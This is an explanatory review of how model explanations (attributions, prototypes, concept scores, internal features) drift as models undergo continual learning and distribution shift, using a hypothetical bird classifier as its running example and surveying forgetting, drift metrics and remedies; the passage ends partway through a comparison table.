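# Can explanations stay stable while a model keeps learning? Interpretability under distribution shift and continual learning

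## What is continual learning, and what kinds of explanation does it put at risk?

Continual learning means training one machine-learning model on a sequence of datasets, with little or no access to the earlier ones. Researchers call each round of training a task. The aim is for the model to gain new abilities while keeping its old ones. A team with enough storage and computing power can instead retrain from scratch on all its data whenever new data arrives. Many teams can't do this, and *Class-incremental learning* (Masana, Liu and colleagues, 2020) mentions obstacles such as robots' limited memory, privacy rules that prevent long-term storage of patients' data, and the energy needed to retrain large models.

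Interpretability research tries to show why a model produces a given output. An explanation may be a heat map over a photograph, a score for a named trait, or a comparison with a known example. Most of these methods are designed for a model that has finished training. In continual learning, the model keeps training, so an explanation that was correct in March may be wrong by June, even if the model's accuracy has not changed.

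The running example is a hypothetical classifier for bird photographs. Its makers train it first on ducks and gulls, then on warblers and vireos, then on other groups. Real bird identification apps also add species in stages. The makers of Merlin, an app from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, need more than 150 recordings of a species before they can train it to identify that species by sound. In February 2026, only 20% of the world's bird species had enough recordings.

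### Changes in the data and changes in the model

An explanation depends on a model and an input, and either can change.

Even when a model is fixed, its typical explanation can change if its inputs do. If birdwatchers start sending winter photographs to a classifier unchanged since summer, any single photograph still gets the prediction it would have got before, but the typical explanation across all photographs can change. *Explanation Shift* (2023) gives a minimal example, a model that adds two numbers, X₁ + X₂. In training, X₁ lies between 0 and 1 and X₂ between 1 and 2. Later the two ranges swap. The sums have the same distribution as before, so monitoring only the predictions would miss the swap. It shows up in attributions, which score how much each input contributed to the output. Measured against the training averages, X₁'s average contribution rises from 0 to +1, while X₂'s falls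 from 0 to −1. *ShapShift* (2026) also deals with fixed models, and traces a shift in their average prediction to changes in particular subgroups of the inputs.

Updating a model can change its output even when the input stays the same. In a forum thread titled *iNaturalist bird recognition regressed in the last month or so*, a user of that wildlife-recording site reports that its model correctly identified a very bad old photograph of a short-toed snake eagle a couple of months earlier but now gets it wrong. Another participant attributes this to bad luck in the training samples. This is one anecdote with an unsettled cause, but it illustrates the situation that matters most here, where a model with different weights receives the same image.

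When a deployed system retrains on the photographs its users send, the model and its inputs change together, so a shift in the explanations could come from either. Running the old and new models on the same stored photographs separates the two causes.

Data can change in several ways, and the kind of change affects what the model should keep. Let X be a photograph and Y its correct species. Covariate shift is a change in P(X), the mix of photographs that arrive, while P(Y | X), the right answer for a given photograph, stays the same. In autumn, for example, more photographs show young gulls in brown plumage, but they are still gulls. Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X) itself. (This "concept" is unrelated to the human-named concepts that some explanations use.) *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) calls concept drift perhaps the hardest shift to adapt to, because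 P(Y | X) is what a classifier estimates.

Bird classification offers real cases of concept drift because ornithologists keep revising the species list. In its 2025 taxonomy update, eBird, the Cornell Lab's database of sightings, split the Warbling Vireo into an eastern and a western species (eBird, 2025). A photograph correctly labeled "Warbling Vireo" before the update had an outdated label afterward, though the bird was the same. The two new species look nearly identical and differ mainly in song and breeding range, so some photographs no longer have a single defensible label, and eBird files doubtful records under "Eastern/Western". The American Ornithological Society's *Proposals 2026-A* lists a similar split of the Willet, a shorebird, into two species as passed.

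New classes can also arrive, as when the classifier meets its first warbler. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls this "semantic shift", while other papers classify it as label shift, a term that more often means a change in how common each class is. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) makes a more useful distinction between virtual drift, in which the old answers remain right, and real drift, in which old answers become wrong. The brown gulls and the new warblers are both virtual drift, and the vireos are real drift. Continual-learning research has mostly studied virtual drift, where any forgetting is a loss, but under real drift a good learner should forget some of what it learned.

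Three standard test settings follow from this. In class-incremental learning, each task brings new species, and the model must choose among all species so far. Task-incremental learning makes the choice easier by supplying a task label, so for a photograph from the task with ducks and gulls, the model only has to tell ducks from gulls. In domain-incremental learning, the possible answers stay the same and only the inputs change. Researchers report task-aware accuracy when the model receives the task label and task-agnostic accuracy when it does not.

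### How a network forgets

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of performance on earlier data caused by training on later data. Cossu and colleagues demonstrate it with the textbook case of a network trained on handwritten 0s and 1s, then on 2s and 3s, and so on in pairs. Without countermeasures, the network's accuracy on the earlier digits falls almost to zero because it predicts only the latest pair.

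The bird classifier has two parts. Its backbone turns a photograph x into a list of internal features, φ(x). Its output layer has one weight vector w for each species and gives that species the score w · φ(x). The classifier predicts the species with the highest score. Forgetting can occur in either part.

Learning the second task can damage what the backbone learned from the first because both tasks use the same backbone weights. For each batch of photographs, training computes a loss, which measures the error, and a gradient, which gives the direction in weight space that raises the loss fastest. It then moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. During the second task, every photograph shows a warbler or a vireo, so the loss doesn't measure errors on ducks. A weight that helped detect the edge of a duck's bill will still change if changing it helps with warblers. After thousands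 of these steps, the features the backbone used to recognize ducks have changed.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, work out how large the damage should be. Let Δθ be the total change in the weights during the new task and H the matrix of second derivatives of the old task's loss. The old task's training ended near a minimum, where the slope is about zero, so the leading term is the curvature:

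rise in old loss ≈ ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ

Only a few directions in weight space have high curvature, so a random Δθ would mostly miss them and cause negligible forgetting. In these experiments, however, nearly 10% of the actual update fell along the 0.06% of directions to which the old task was most sensitive, and this alignment multiplied forgetting by roughly a thousand. It appeared even when the old task was image classification and the new one was judging the sentiment of text, so similar data cannot be the whole cause. Peng and colleagues attribute the alignment to the old weights. Training leaves weight matrices with a few dominant directions, which concentrate both the old task's sensitivities and the new task's gradients in the same small subspace. They derive this for simplified multi-layer linear networks, but the alignment also appears in ordinary networks.

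*A Spectral Perspective on Catastrophic Forgetting* (Kallel, Jamoussi and colleagues, 2026) supports this picture with a different kind of test. In a robot-control network, an image classifier and the language model GPT-2, it identified the directions in each weight matrix whose strength falls outside the range expected of a random matrix. Undoing the part of a later task's weight change that involved those directions lowered the loss on earlier tasks in 16 of 18 comparisons. It also damaged the newly learned task, because old and new learning draw on the same directions.

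How much two tasks interfere also depends on which features they share. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) analyses a toy model in which tasks with entirely separate features don't interfere, and tasks that use shared features in the same way interfere little. Interference is worst in between, when both tasks activate the same features but need them for conflicting purposes. Tasks that cover different groups of birds are probably close to this worst case, since every bird has a bill and wings but the distinguishing details differ from one group to the next.

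The output layer fails in a simpler way. Each photograph of a warbler pushes that warbler's weight vector towards φ(x) and the vectors of all other species away from it. Ducks are never the right answer during the second task, so their vectors are only pushed away. The result is task-recency bias, a tendency to assign everything to the newest classes. Storing a few old photographs reduces the bias but does not remove it, because new examples still far outnumber old ones (*New Insights on Relieving Task-Recency Bias for Online Class Incremental Learning*, 2023). *Large Scale Incremental Learning* (2019) trained a network on 100 image classes, 20 at a time, and found a strong bias towards the last 20. Retraining only the final layer on all the data, with the backbone frozen, confirmed that this layer was heavily biased.

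Masana and colleagues add another cause, which they call inter-task confusion. The classifier never sees a gull and a vireo in the same round of training, so it has no opportunity to learn how they differ.

Continual learning can damage a network's output layer without damaging its backbone. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, tested for both kinds of damage by freezing a trained backbone and fitting a new linear classifier, called a probe, to its features for the old classes. Forgetting is shallow if the probe succeeds where the network's own output layer fails, and deep if the probe fails too. Across several image collections, including one of 200 bird species, a small store of old examples prevented deep forgetting, but shallow forgetting persisted until the store held nearly all the old data. Backbones pretrained on other images showed hardly any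 deep forgetting. A classifier may therefore mislabel a duck as a warbler while its backbone still separates the two, and an explanation drawn from the backbone may stay accurate longer than one drawn from the output.

### Stability, plasticity and a stricter definition of forgetting

Stability is a model's ability to keep what it has learned, and plasticity is its ability to learn something new. Methods trade one against the other. Freezing every weight preserves the classifier's ability to recognize ducks but prevents it from learning to recognize a vireo. Plasticity can also decline on its own. *Why Do Neural Networks Forget* (2026) describes networks that lose the ability to form new features after long sequences of tasks.

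Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026), in *To Retain or to Adapt?*, dispute most of the field's view that a model trained jointly on all tasks is the ideal. They compare a learner that trains on everything so far with one that resets and trains only on the current task, using equal compute per update. Old knowledge gives the first learner a head start, but where it conflicts with the current task, it also makes the final solution less accurate for that task. If the task lasts long enough, this permanent error outweighs the early gain. Their argument concerns only performance on current data, so joint training remains the right standard where people need the old abilities for their own sake.

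The usual measure of forgetting is a subtraction: accuracy on ducks and gulls just after the first task, minus accuracy on them now. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting Is Everywhere*, argue that this mixes up several things, and they propose a definition that makes no reference to accuracy. Give the classifier unlabelled photographs, draw labels for them at random from its own predicted probabilities, and train it on the result. These labels contain no information that the classifier did not already hold, so on average its predictions should stay where they were. Any average change is information lost. In symbols, the propensity to forget over k updates is

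Γₖ(t) = D(q ‖ qₖ*)

where q is the distribution of the model's predictions before the updates, qₖ* is the average distribution after k updates on self-generated data, and D measures the difference between them.

Sanati and colleagues prove that exact Bayesian updating, in which a learner revises its probabilities strictly by Bayes' rule, scores zero on their measure of forgetting. The learner's parameters still change with every observation, so a change in parameters is not in itself forgetting. Ordinary neural-network training scored above zero in all their experiments, including those where the data never shifted, and the fastest learning came with a moderate amount of forgetting. Their account also bears directly on explanations, because it points out that a model's behaviour can change a good deal without changing its accuracy, which is only a single number.

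### The families of remedy

Replay is the most popular remedy. The team keeps a small store of old photographs and mixes some into each new batch, so the loss again includes a term for ducks. Masana and colleagues found that plain training with stored examples outperformed more complex methods in several settings. Replay can't be used under an exemplar-free rule, which forbids keeping any old data.

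Weight regularisation adds a penalty for moving weights that mattered before. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the best-known version, minimises

L_new(θ) + ½ Σᵢ Ωᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ* is the value of weight i at the end of the previous task and Ωᵢ is its importance. EWC estimates importance from the Fisher information, roughly how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to a small change in that weight. Important weights become stiff and the others stay free. The estimate holds only for the data and the weights at which EWC computed it, and Sanati and colleagues note that it does not guarantee that the model's behaviour as a whole survives.

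Distillation constrains a model's outputs but not its weights. In Learning without Forgetting (LwF), a frozen copy of the old model processes the new photographs, and the updated model must reproduce the copy's scores for the old species while it learns the new ones. This requires no old photographs. Masana and colleagues found that distillation methods did better than weight penalties in exemplar-free class-incremental learning.

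The crudest option is to freeze weights. A team may freeze the whole backbone and train only new output weights, or freeze only the output weights for species absent from the current task. In *Incremental Learning with Repetition via Pseudo-Feature Projection* (2025), the second method alone removed much of the recency bias. Adding modules goes further by giving each task some parameters of its own, but the model keeps growing.

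All these methods work better when warblers arrive than when the vireo is split into separate species. Cossu and colleagues warn that replay and regularisation can send conflicting signals under real drift. For example, replaying a stored photograph labelled "Warbling Vireo" keeps training the model on a label that is now wrong. Cossu and colleagues think separate modules work better, because a team can retire one without affecting the others.

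Stream learning is a related field with different priorities. A stream learner typically sees each example once, must predict before it receives the label, and has tight limits on time and memory. It is scored only on current data, so it can forget old data as soon as the data change. In continual learning, the model usually receives a whole task at once, can make many passes over it, and is then tested on held-out data from every earlier task. Online continual learning lies between the two: data arrive in small batches, but performance on past data still matters. Methods for explaining models on streams need separate treatment.

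### The explanations at risk

Five kinds of explanation recur in this literature, and each tells the reader something different about the same photograph of a duck.

- An attribution scores each part of the input by its contribution to the output; for images it takes the form of a saliency map, which shows where the evidence lay.
- A prototype is a learned reference pattern, usually a part of an object, and it tells the reader what a region of the photograph resembles, such as the flat bill of a typical duck.
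- A named concept is a human-readable attribute such as "webbed feet", and its score tells the reader how strongly the model registered that attribute.
- A counterfactual gives a small change to the input that would have altered the prediction, for instance a narrower bill that would have turned "duck" into "gull".
- An internal feature is a pattern in the network's own activity, which Masip and colleagues, like most of the field, treat as a direction in the space of activations; it tells the reader what the network represents on the way to its answer.

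Some of these explanations come from a separate procedure that takes the trained model and computes a saliency map or searches for a counterfactual, without affecting the prediction. Internal features usually belong in this group too, because researchers often extract them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's activity as a few active features from a large dictionary. Other explanations are part of the model's own computation. A prototype network computes its class scores from the similarities between image regions and prototypes, and a concept bottleneck model scores named concepts, then computes its prediction from those scores alone.

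The two designs run different risks as learning continues. A team can recompute a saliency map after every update, so the map refers to the current model, though it may contradict the one a user saw last month. A sparse autoencoder, however, is trained on the activity of a particular version of the network, so it can go out of date as the network changes. With a built-in explanation, training the classifier on vireos can also change the prototypes and concept scores for ducks. The score labeled "webbed feet" still enters the calculation as designed, but it may no longer respond to webbed feet.

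## Why do explanations change when a model is updated, and which changes are errors?

A "webbed feet" score that no longer responds to webbed feet is an error, because it misdescribes how the model reached its answer. Other changes in an explanation are correct, and some are accurate descriptions of a model that has become worse. Four causes can change the explanation of a photograph that has not itself changed:

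- The model's reasons changed because the right answers or the set of possible classes changed.
- The model came to rely on a spurious cue, something that accompanies the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere.
- A unit of the explanation, such as a neuron or a concept score, kept its label but now responds to something different.
- The explanation method is noisy and gives varying results even for an unchanged model.

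If the right answers changed, the old explanation is out of date. If the model learned a spurious cue, the new explanation may be an accurate description of a flawed model. A stale label or a noisy method makes the explanation itself wrong.

### Two features that always agree

Suppose every duck in the training photographs has a flat bill and sits on a pond, while every gull has a pointed bill and stands on a beach. Let x₁ be 1 if the bill is flat and 0 otherwise, and let x₂ be 1 if the background is a pond and 0 otherwise. The two features are equal in every training photograph. The classifier's duck score is initially f = x₁, and an update changes it to f = x₂. The score doesn't change for any photograph in which the two features are equal, so accuracy on these photographs stays the same.

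The attribution reverses. Shapley values, a common kind of attribution, add the features one at a time and average each feature's effect over all possible orders. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compare two versions. For a linear model with weights βᵢ, the "interventional" version gives feature i the value

φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

where μᵢ is the feature's average. If half the photographs show ducks, both averages are ½. A duck on a pond then has attributions of (½, 0) before the update and (0, ½) after it. All the credit has moved from the bill to the pond.

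The harm appears when someone photographs a duck on a beach, where x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The old model scores it 1 and the new model scores it 0. A test set of only ducks on ponds and gulls on beaches could not have revealed this difference.

The "observational" version of Shapley values would have missed it too. It uses the expected score once a feature is known, and knowing either feature here reveals the other, so the two get equal credit, (¼, ¼), both before and after the update. Chen and colleagues show the same effect on health data, where a linear model predicted death within five years without using body mass index. The observational values still gave body mass index some credit, because it correlates with features the model did use. Chen and colleagues recommend observational values for learning about the world and interventional values for learning about a particular model, which is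 the aim when checking an update. Critics object that interventional values require running the model on combinations of features that never occur in the data, but this helps here, because the old and new models differ only on such combinations.

### The least an attribution must change

Many attribution methods satisfy a property called completeness. The attributions for an input x add up to the difference between the model's output for x and its output for a baseline, such as a blank image. Call this difference d. Suppose an update changes the attributions from aᵢ to aᵢ′ and the difference from d to d′. Then

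Σ|aᵢ′ − aᵢ| ≥ |Σ(aᵢ′ − aᵢ)| = |d′ − d|

The inequality holds because rises and falls can cancel in an ordinary sum but not in a sum of absolute values. The equality is completeness, applied before and after the update. If the duck score goes from 2 above its baseline to 5 above it, the attributions must change by at least 3 in total. Attributions that stayed fixed would no longer sum to the score's difference from its baseline. For the same reason, training a network to keep complete attributions fixed also limits how much its scores can change relative to their baselines.

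The actual change can be much larger than this minimum. In the pond example, d is ½ before and after, so the minimum is zero, but the attributions change by 1 in total. Any change above the minimum means some attributions rose while others fell.

The bound also allows some kinds of stability. If two features' attributions both rise from 1 to 2.5, each feature keeps half the credit, so a measure based on shares or rankings would show no change. The output can also rise without changing any attribution, as long as the baseline output rises by the same amount.

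### Changes that ought to happen

Whether an explanation should change depends first on what happened to the data.

| What changed | Example | Should the explanation of an old photograph change? |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of inputs (covariate shift) | More young gulls in brown plumage | Only if the new photographs show that an old cue was unreliable |
| The right answers (concept drift) | The Warbling Vireo becomes two species | Yes, for the affected species |
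| The set of classes | Warblers join ducks and gulls | Often, because there are more species to rule out |
| How common each class is (label shift) | Gulls become twice as common | No; all gull scores can rise equally, including the baseline |
| Nothing, apart from a new random seed | The team retrains on the same photographs | No |

When a model learns new classes, its explanations can change correctly, though the change is easy to mistake for an error. Ducks and gulls both have webbed feet, so webbed feet don't help tell them apart. Once warblers are added, webbed feet become good evidence for a duck, and explanations should start to mention them. *Regularizing Modality Contribution Drift in Multimodal Continual Learning* (Zhang, Chu et al., 2026) analyses this effect for explanations of how strongly a model favours one class over its competitors. Adding competitors generally changes the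 contributions, even if the scores of the old classes stay the same. The paper therefore keeps the original list of competitors when comparing two versions of a model. If the explanation of "duck rather than gull" has also changed, competition from warblers is not the whole reason.

Covariate shift is harder to judge, because an explanation can rightly change even though the right answer for each old photograph stays the same. A classifier that relied on white plumage to recognize gulls should rely on it less after training on brown gulls, so its explanations of white gulls should change too.

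*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) tested old explanations under covariate shift, using card transaction records that included fraud. Between 54% and 70% of the features changed their distribution significantly after the training period, while two tests detected no concept drift. The model was an isolation forest, which flags transactions that are unusually easy to separate from the rest. To test an explanation, Ozechi replaced the five features it ranked highest with their typical values and measured how much the model's score changed. In retrained models, replacing the features ranked highest by the old model's explanations changed the score 72–77% as much as replacing those ranked highest by fresh explanations, and about 14 to 16 times as much as replacing randomly chosen features. The gap between old and fresh explanations did not widen over the four later periods.

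Ozechi sensibly concludes that teams should regenerate explanations after every update, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap was due to the drift. An isolation forest learns what is unusual among the inputs and never uses the fraud labels, so a change in the inputs changes what it models. The experiment also didn't include a second forest trained on the old data with a new random seed, which might have shown a gap too. The explanations also captured little of the decision, since replacing the top five of 376 features moved the score by only about 4% even when the explanation was fresh.

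### Moving to a spurious cue

A shift from bills to ponds is an error in the model, and an accurate explanation should reveal it. In *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, Dhayalkar (2026) deliberately planted such a cue while fine-tuning two small language models to judge the sentiment of film reviews and to decide whether a sentence answers a question. In training, 80% of the examples began with a special token that matched the correct label, while the validation examples had no such token. The share of attribution given to this token peaked around the third of five epochs (passes through the data), while validation accuracy stayed fairly high.

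Peak accuracy, however, was 1.3 to 4.4 percentage points lower than in runs without the planted token. A team that had only the affected model would have had little reason to suspect a problem, since the model was still around 90% accurate on film reviews.

Dhayalkar also measured how much the attributions changed between consecutive epochs, and defined a "stabilization point" after which they changed little. Every run reached this point at the third epoch, with or without the planted cue. Explanations can therefore stabilize just as quickly when a model relies on the wrong features, so stability alone is no evidence that it relies on the right ones.

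*Where is the Truth?* (Busch, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) argues that learning in sequence makes spurious cues harder to avoid. If ducks sit on ponds in the first batch of photographs and stand on beaches in the second, a model trained on both batches together can easily learn to ignore the background. A model trained on the first batch alone has no evidence that ducks can appear without ponds. Busch and colleagues found that standard continual-learning methods fail to ignore cues of this kind. *Continual Feature Selection* (2022) used a similar test, in which the training images contained a coloured square that matched the right label, and the colours changed with each task. The test images had no square, so a model that had learned only the squares would fail on them.

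Replay and distillation may make this problem worse, because both are designed to preserve the old model's behaviour. If the stored photographs all show ducks on ponds, neither method can distinguish reliance on the duck from reliance on the pond.

### Stable features do not guarantee stable reasons

Zhang and colleagues prove that keeping the backbone's internal features fixed is not enough to prevent unwanted changes. They study models with several modalities, or kinds of input, such as a bird classifier that receives both a photograph and a sound recording.

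Let B(S) be the log-odds of the right class when the model receives only the modalities in the set S. The photograph's contribution is B(photo) − B(nothing), and the sound's is B(sound) − B(nothing). A third term covers their interaction:

B(both) − B(photo) − B(sound) + B(nothing)

The three terms add up to B(both) − B(nothing), so these contributions satisfy completeness, with an empty input as the baseline.

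The proof is a counterexample. Let the internal representation be (0, 0) for no input, (1, 0) for the photograph alone, (0, 1) for the sound alone and (1, 1) for both. The output stage multiplies the representation by a pair of weights, and an update changes only these weights, from (0, 0) to (1, −1). The photograph's contribution goes from 0 to 1 and the sound's from 0 to −1, but the score for both together is still 0. In a second example from the paper, different weights also turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

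The pond example has the same structure, because its features stay fixed while the weights on them change. Zhang and colleagues also give a general limit on how far the contribution of a set of modalities T can move:

|C_new(T) − C_old(T)| ≤ Σ_{S⊆T} (L·Δu(S) + Δg(S))

Here Δu(S) is the change in the representation, L is the maximum factor by which the new output stage can magnify such a change, and Δg(S) is the change in the output stage's response to the old representation. Stabilizing the backbone reduces Δu but not Δg. This matters in practice because Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann found that forgetting often affects the output layer while the backbone stays largely intact.

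The experiments in the same paper fit the proof. They used two datasets, one of video clips with sound and one of human activities recorded by video and motion sensors. They measured the drift in contributions from the moment a model learned each task, keeping the original competing classes. iCaRL, a method that combines replay with distillation, forgot less than plain training but reduced contribution drift by only 4–5%. Adding either of two methods that stabilize representations cut representation drift by 59–70% but contribution drift by only 7–20%.

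Some of this drift was unavoidable, since contributions have to change when the total score does. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared video-clip cases whose total scores had changed by similar amounts. With iCaRL, classes with high contribution drift still showed more forgetting, 74.5% against 63.8% for those with lower drift. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a redistribution of credit is a warning sign apart from any change in the total score.

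Their remedy penalizes the new model when its contributions differ from the previous version's. On the video clips, it halved iCaRL's contribution drift and raised average accuracy from 64.2% to 71.9%. However, training took about 50% longer, and raising the penalty from its lowest to its highest setting reduced accuracy on new tasks from 76.9% to 74.6%. For a few classes, drift fell but forgetting rose, perhaps because the penalty blocked useful changes. The penalty would also preserve a model's reliance on ponds just as readily as its reliance on bills.

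### When the internal code changes but performance does not

Some changes inside a network have no visible effect on its behaviour. Neuroscientists call this representational drift, having observed that which neurons are active during a familiar task can change over days or weeks while an animal performs the task as well as before. *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to artificial networks as well. It defines drift as changes in the representation of a task that accumulate, instead of fluctuating around a fixed state, while performance on the task stays the same. If performance falls, the change counts as forgetting.

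They expect the amount of drift to depend on the continual-learning method. Penalties on weight changes and separate modules for each task should suppress drift, while replay and distillation should allow it, because they constrain the network's outputs but let its internal representations change.

Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, trained image classifiers on 20 tasks of five classes each and, after every task, ran the same images from the first task through the network. With plain training, the network lost its ability to do the earlier tasks. Replay preserved that ability, but the network's internal response to the old images still moved steadily further from the original. Distillation produced an intermediate amount of drift. The weight penalty in elastic weight consolidation nearly froze the representations, but the network then learned later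 tasks poorly.

A second experiment used a recurrent network, which processes its inputs over time, on 18 tasks modelled on laboratory tests of cognition. With replay, almost all accuracies were at least 95%, but the correlation between the network's earliest and latest activity on the same task fell to 0.59.

Si and Qin then combined replay with a penalty that holds the first task's representation in place. As they strengthened the penalty, drift fell and accuracy on the first task held steady, but accuracy on new tasks declined. Suppressing drift can therefore restrict later learning, though the experiment does not show that drift itself helps, since the penalty may have blocked other useful changes. Si and Qin accept that a different penalty might interfere less with new learning. They also told the network which task each test image came from, and they did not compare the four methods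 at equal levels of learning and retention.

The results for weight penalties probably depend on how strong the penalty is. *Lost or Hidden?* (Filus, Corizzo and colleagues, 2026) also tested elastic weight consolidation on image classifiers and found that it lost track of old features about as badly as plain training did.

Representational drift affects some explanations more than others. Interventional Shapley values depend only on how a model's outputs respond to its inputs, so they don't change if the updated model gives the same output as the old one for every possible input, even if its internals are very different. Equal accuracy on a test set doesn't guarantee this, because two equally accurate models can still give different outputs. Explanations that name particular neurons or internal directions can fail after an update even if the model's behaviour is identical.

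### Labels that outlive their meaning

*Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) shows how quickly labels on neurons can go out of date. The study followed OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for programming, through two trillion tokens of training. For each of 169 elements of the Python language, such as the "for" loop, it identified the 5% of neurons that responded most strongly. For 16 of these elements, it could also measure the model's errors at places where Python's grammar determines the next token. These errors stopped falling within the first 4% of training, but the sets of neurons for all 169 elements were still changing at the end.

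Wilam disabled the old neurons to check whether they still mattered. At the end of training, removing an element's current neurons raised the loss by 0.40 nats (a unit of prediction error) more than removing a random set of the same size. Removing the set identified early in training raised it by only 0.14 nats more than removing a random set, which was statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Someone who had labeled those early neurons "for loop" would have been right at the time and mostly wrong later, though the model handled loops as well as ever. The result comes from a single model, but it suggests that labels can become inaccurate during ordinary training, without a sequence of separate tasks or any particular change in the data.

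A label may also fail because the network now represents the same information differently, in which case the information can still be recovered. Filus and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on a network's internal activity after one task and reapplied it after later tasks. Many of its features appeared to have vanished, but many returned when the team fitted a linear map from the new activity back to the old. When the network was trained on a pair of 20-class tasks using the Learning without Forgetting method, almost none were still missing after this mapping. Recovery became somewhat harder as more tasks followed.

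This fits another of Si and Qin's measurements, in which the response to each image drifted but the pattern of similarities between images changed much less, except in the earliest part of the network. A rotation of the whole internal code would have that effect, and a linear map can undo a rotation. Filus and colleagues propose classifying features as retained, recovered by the map, still decodable by a separate classifier, or lost. The "decodable" category is broad because it includes any feature that the classifier detects even slightly.

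In these cases, people make an error when they keep using a unit's label without checking what the unit now responds to, even if the model has made no mistake.

### Separating the causes

The first step is to determine how much of a change is noise. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proposes a reliability score based on how much the attributions for one input vary across successive versions of a model or retraining runs with different random seeds. A low score means the attributions vary, but it doesn't reveal whether the model or the explanation method is responsible.

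Wilam's design separates measurement noise from changes in the model by measuring every version twice, with two sets of prompts drawn in the same way. The two measurements of a single version agreed on about 84% of an element's neurons. The remaining 16% is measurement noise, so only turnover beyond it counts as a change in the model. The same approach works for saliency maps and Shapley values when they are calculated with random sampling. It is especially important when features are correlated, because Chen and colleagues found that estimates of observational Shapley values need more samples to settle in that case.

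If the change exceeds the noise, the next step is to compare the old and new models on the same photographs, with the same list of competing classes. A revised label or a new species may justify any change that remains. If neither applies, photographs that separate cues that usually appear together, such as ducks on beaches, can show whether the model now relies on a worse reason. For a labeled neuron or concept score, the team should check which images activate it now and try a linear map between the old and new models' activations before concluding that the feature is gone.

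Most of these checks require old photographs, which an exemplar-free rule forbids. As a partial substitute, Zhang and colleagues ran samples from the current task through the old and new models and measured how far the contributions to each old class had moved. On their two datasets, the ranking of old classes by drift correlated at 0.79 and 0.72 with the ranking from real examples of those classes. That is good enough to indicate which old classes need attention, but not to explain any particular old decision.

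## How is explanation drift measured, and how large is it?

Researchers measure explanation drift by calculating the distance between two explanations of the same input. One comes from the updated model. The other, the reference, can come from an earlier version of the model, an offline model (one of the same design, trained on all the data at once) or human annotators. The meaning of a large distance depends on the reference.

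### What to compare the new explanation with

An earlier version of the model is the easiest reference to obtain. The makers of the bird classifier can keep a frozen copy from before the warblers arrived, or just its saliency maps for some stored photographs, and compare every updated version with it. This shows how far the explanations have moved but not whether they improved. A classifier that switches from ponds to bills gets the same score as one that does the reverse. *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) raises this objection to methods that train a network to keep its old saliency maps. If the old network relied on the background, every later version is trained to make the same mistake.

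Measured drift also depends on how old the earlier version is. Dhayalkar compares each epoch with the one before, using 1 minus the rank correlation of the two sets of attributions. This measure can stay low while the total change grows. If each of ten updates moves 5% of the credit from the bill to the pond, each change is small, but half the credit has moved by the end. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by always comparing with the model as it was when it learned the task. *Consistency of Explanations in Evolving Supervised Learning Contexts* proposes assessing the whole sequence of explanations, since users may lose trust when explanations jump suddenly, contradict earlier ones or fluctuate erratically.

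An offline model is trained on all the data at once, so comparing its explanations with those of a sequentially trained model estimates how sequential training changed them. This comparison is for laboratory studies, because a team that could train an offline model after every update would have little need for continual learning. The offline model can also rely on the wrong features. If nearly all the ducks in the full dataset sit on ponds, it may use the ponds to recognize ducks too.

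Human annotation is the only one of these references that doesn't depend on a model. Elisha and colleagues used a dataset of 200 bird species in which people had marked the relevant regions of each photograph. They trained networks on the species in ten stages, then scored the overlap between the saliency maps and the marked regions by dividing the area covered by both by the area covered by either. Two existing methods, MOS and L2P, reached similar accuracy (75.9% and 70.8%), but their overlap scores were 54.2% and 42.0%, so accuracy was a poor guide to which image regions the networks relied on.

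These scores describe only the final network, so they don't show whether a poor map got worse during training or was poor from the start. Annotation also can't separate a bad explanation from a bad model, since an accurate map of a network that relies on ponds will score badly. The explanation method can also affect the score. Elisha and colleagues report 58.8% for their own training method on a convolutional network, against 53.8% for the best alternative, but they used Grad-CAM for the alternatives and a different explanation technique for their own method. Some of the five-point gap may come from that difference.

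### The CLEX protocol

*Drifting explanations in continual learning* (Cossu, Spinnato and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic attempt to measure explanation drift across several kinds of data and network. Its protocol, CLEX (ContinuaL EXplanations), treats the explanations of an offline model as the "ground truth". The paper extends a conference paper, *A Protocol for Continual Explanation of SHAP* (Cossu, Spinnato and colleagues, 2023), which found that replay stabilized attributions in feedforward and convolutional networks.

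Let Sᵢ be the attribution of feature i towards a given class in the continually trained model, Jᵢ the same attribution in the offline model, and K the number of features. Explanation Drift (ED) is

ED = (1/K) (Σᵢ max(0, Sᵢ) − Σᵢ max(0, Jᵢ))²

The formula sets negative attributions to zero, adds up what remains in each map and squares the difference between the totals. Two maps with equal totals therefore have an ED of zero, even if they highlight opposite corners of the image. For example, the four-pixel maps (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1) both add up to 1, so their ED is zero.

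Cossu and colleagues describe ED as a measure of magnitude and add a second measure for location. Pooled ED averages the positive attributions within small blocks, such as 4 × 4 pixels, and then compares the maps block by block:

pooled ED = (1/K′) Σⱼ (pool(max(0, S))ⱼ − pool(max(0, J))ⱼ)²

where K′ is the number of blocks. They also normalize the attributions to a mean of zero and a variance of one, which removes differences in overall scale.

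Zhang and colleagues' drift score covers both aspects. It adds the change in total contribution to the change in each part's share, weighted by the smaller of the two totals. They designed it for contributions from modalities such as sound and images, but the arithmetic also works on the four-pixel maps:

| Measure | Credit moves: (1, 0, 0, 0) → (0, 0, 0, 1) | Credit triples: (1, 0, 0, 0) → (3, 0, 0, 0) |
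|---|---|---|
| ED | 0 | 1 |
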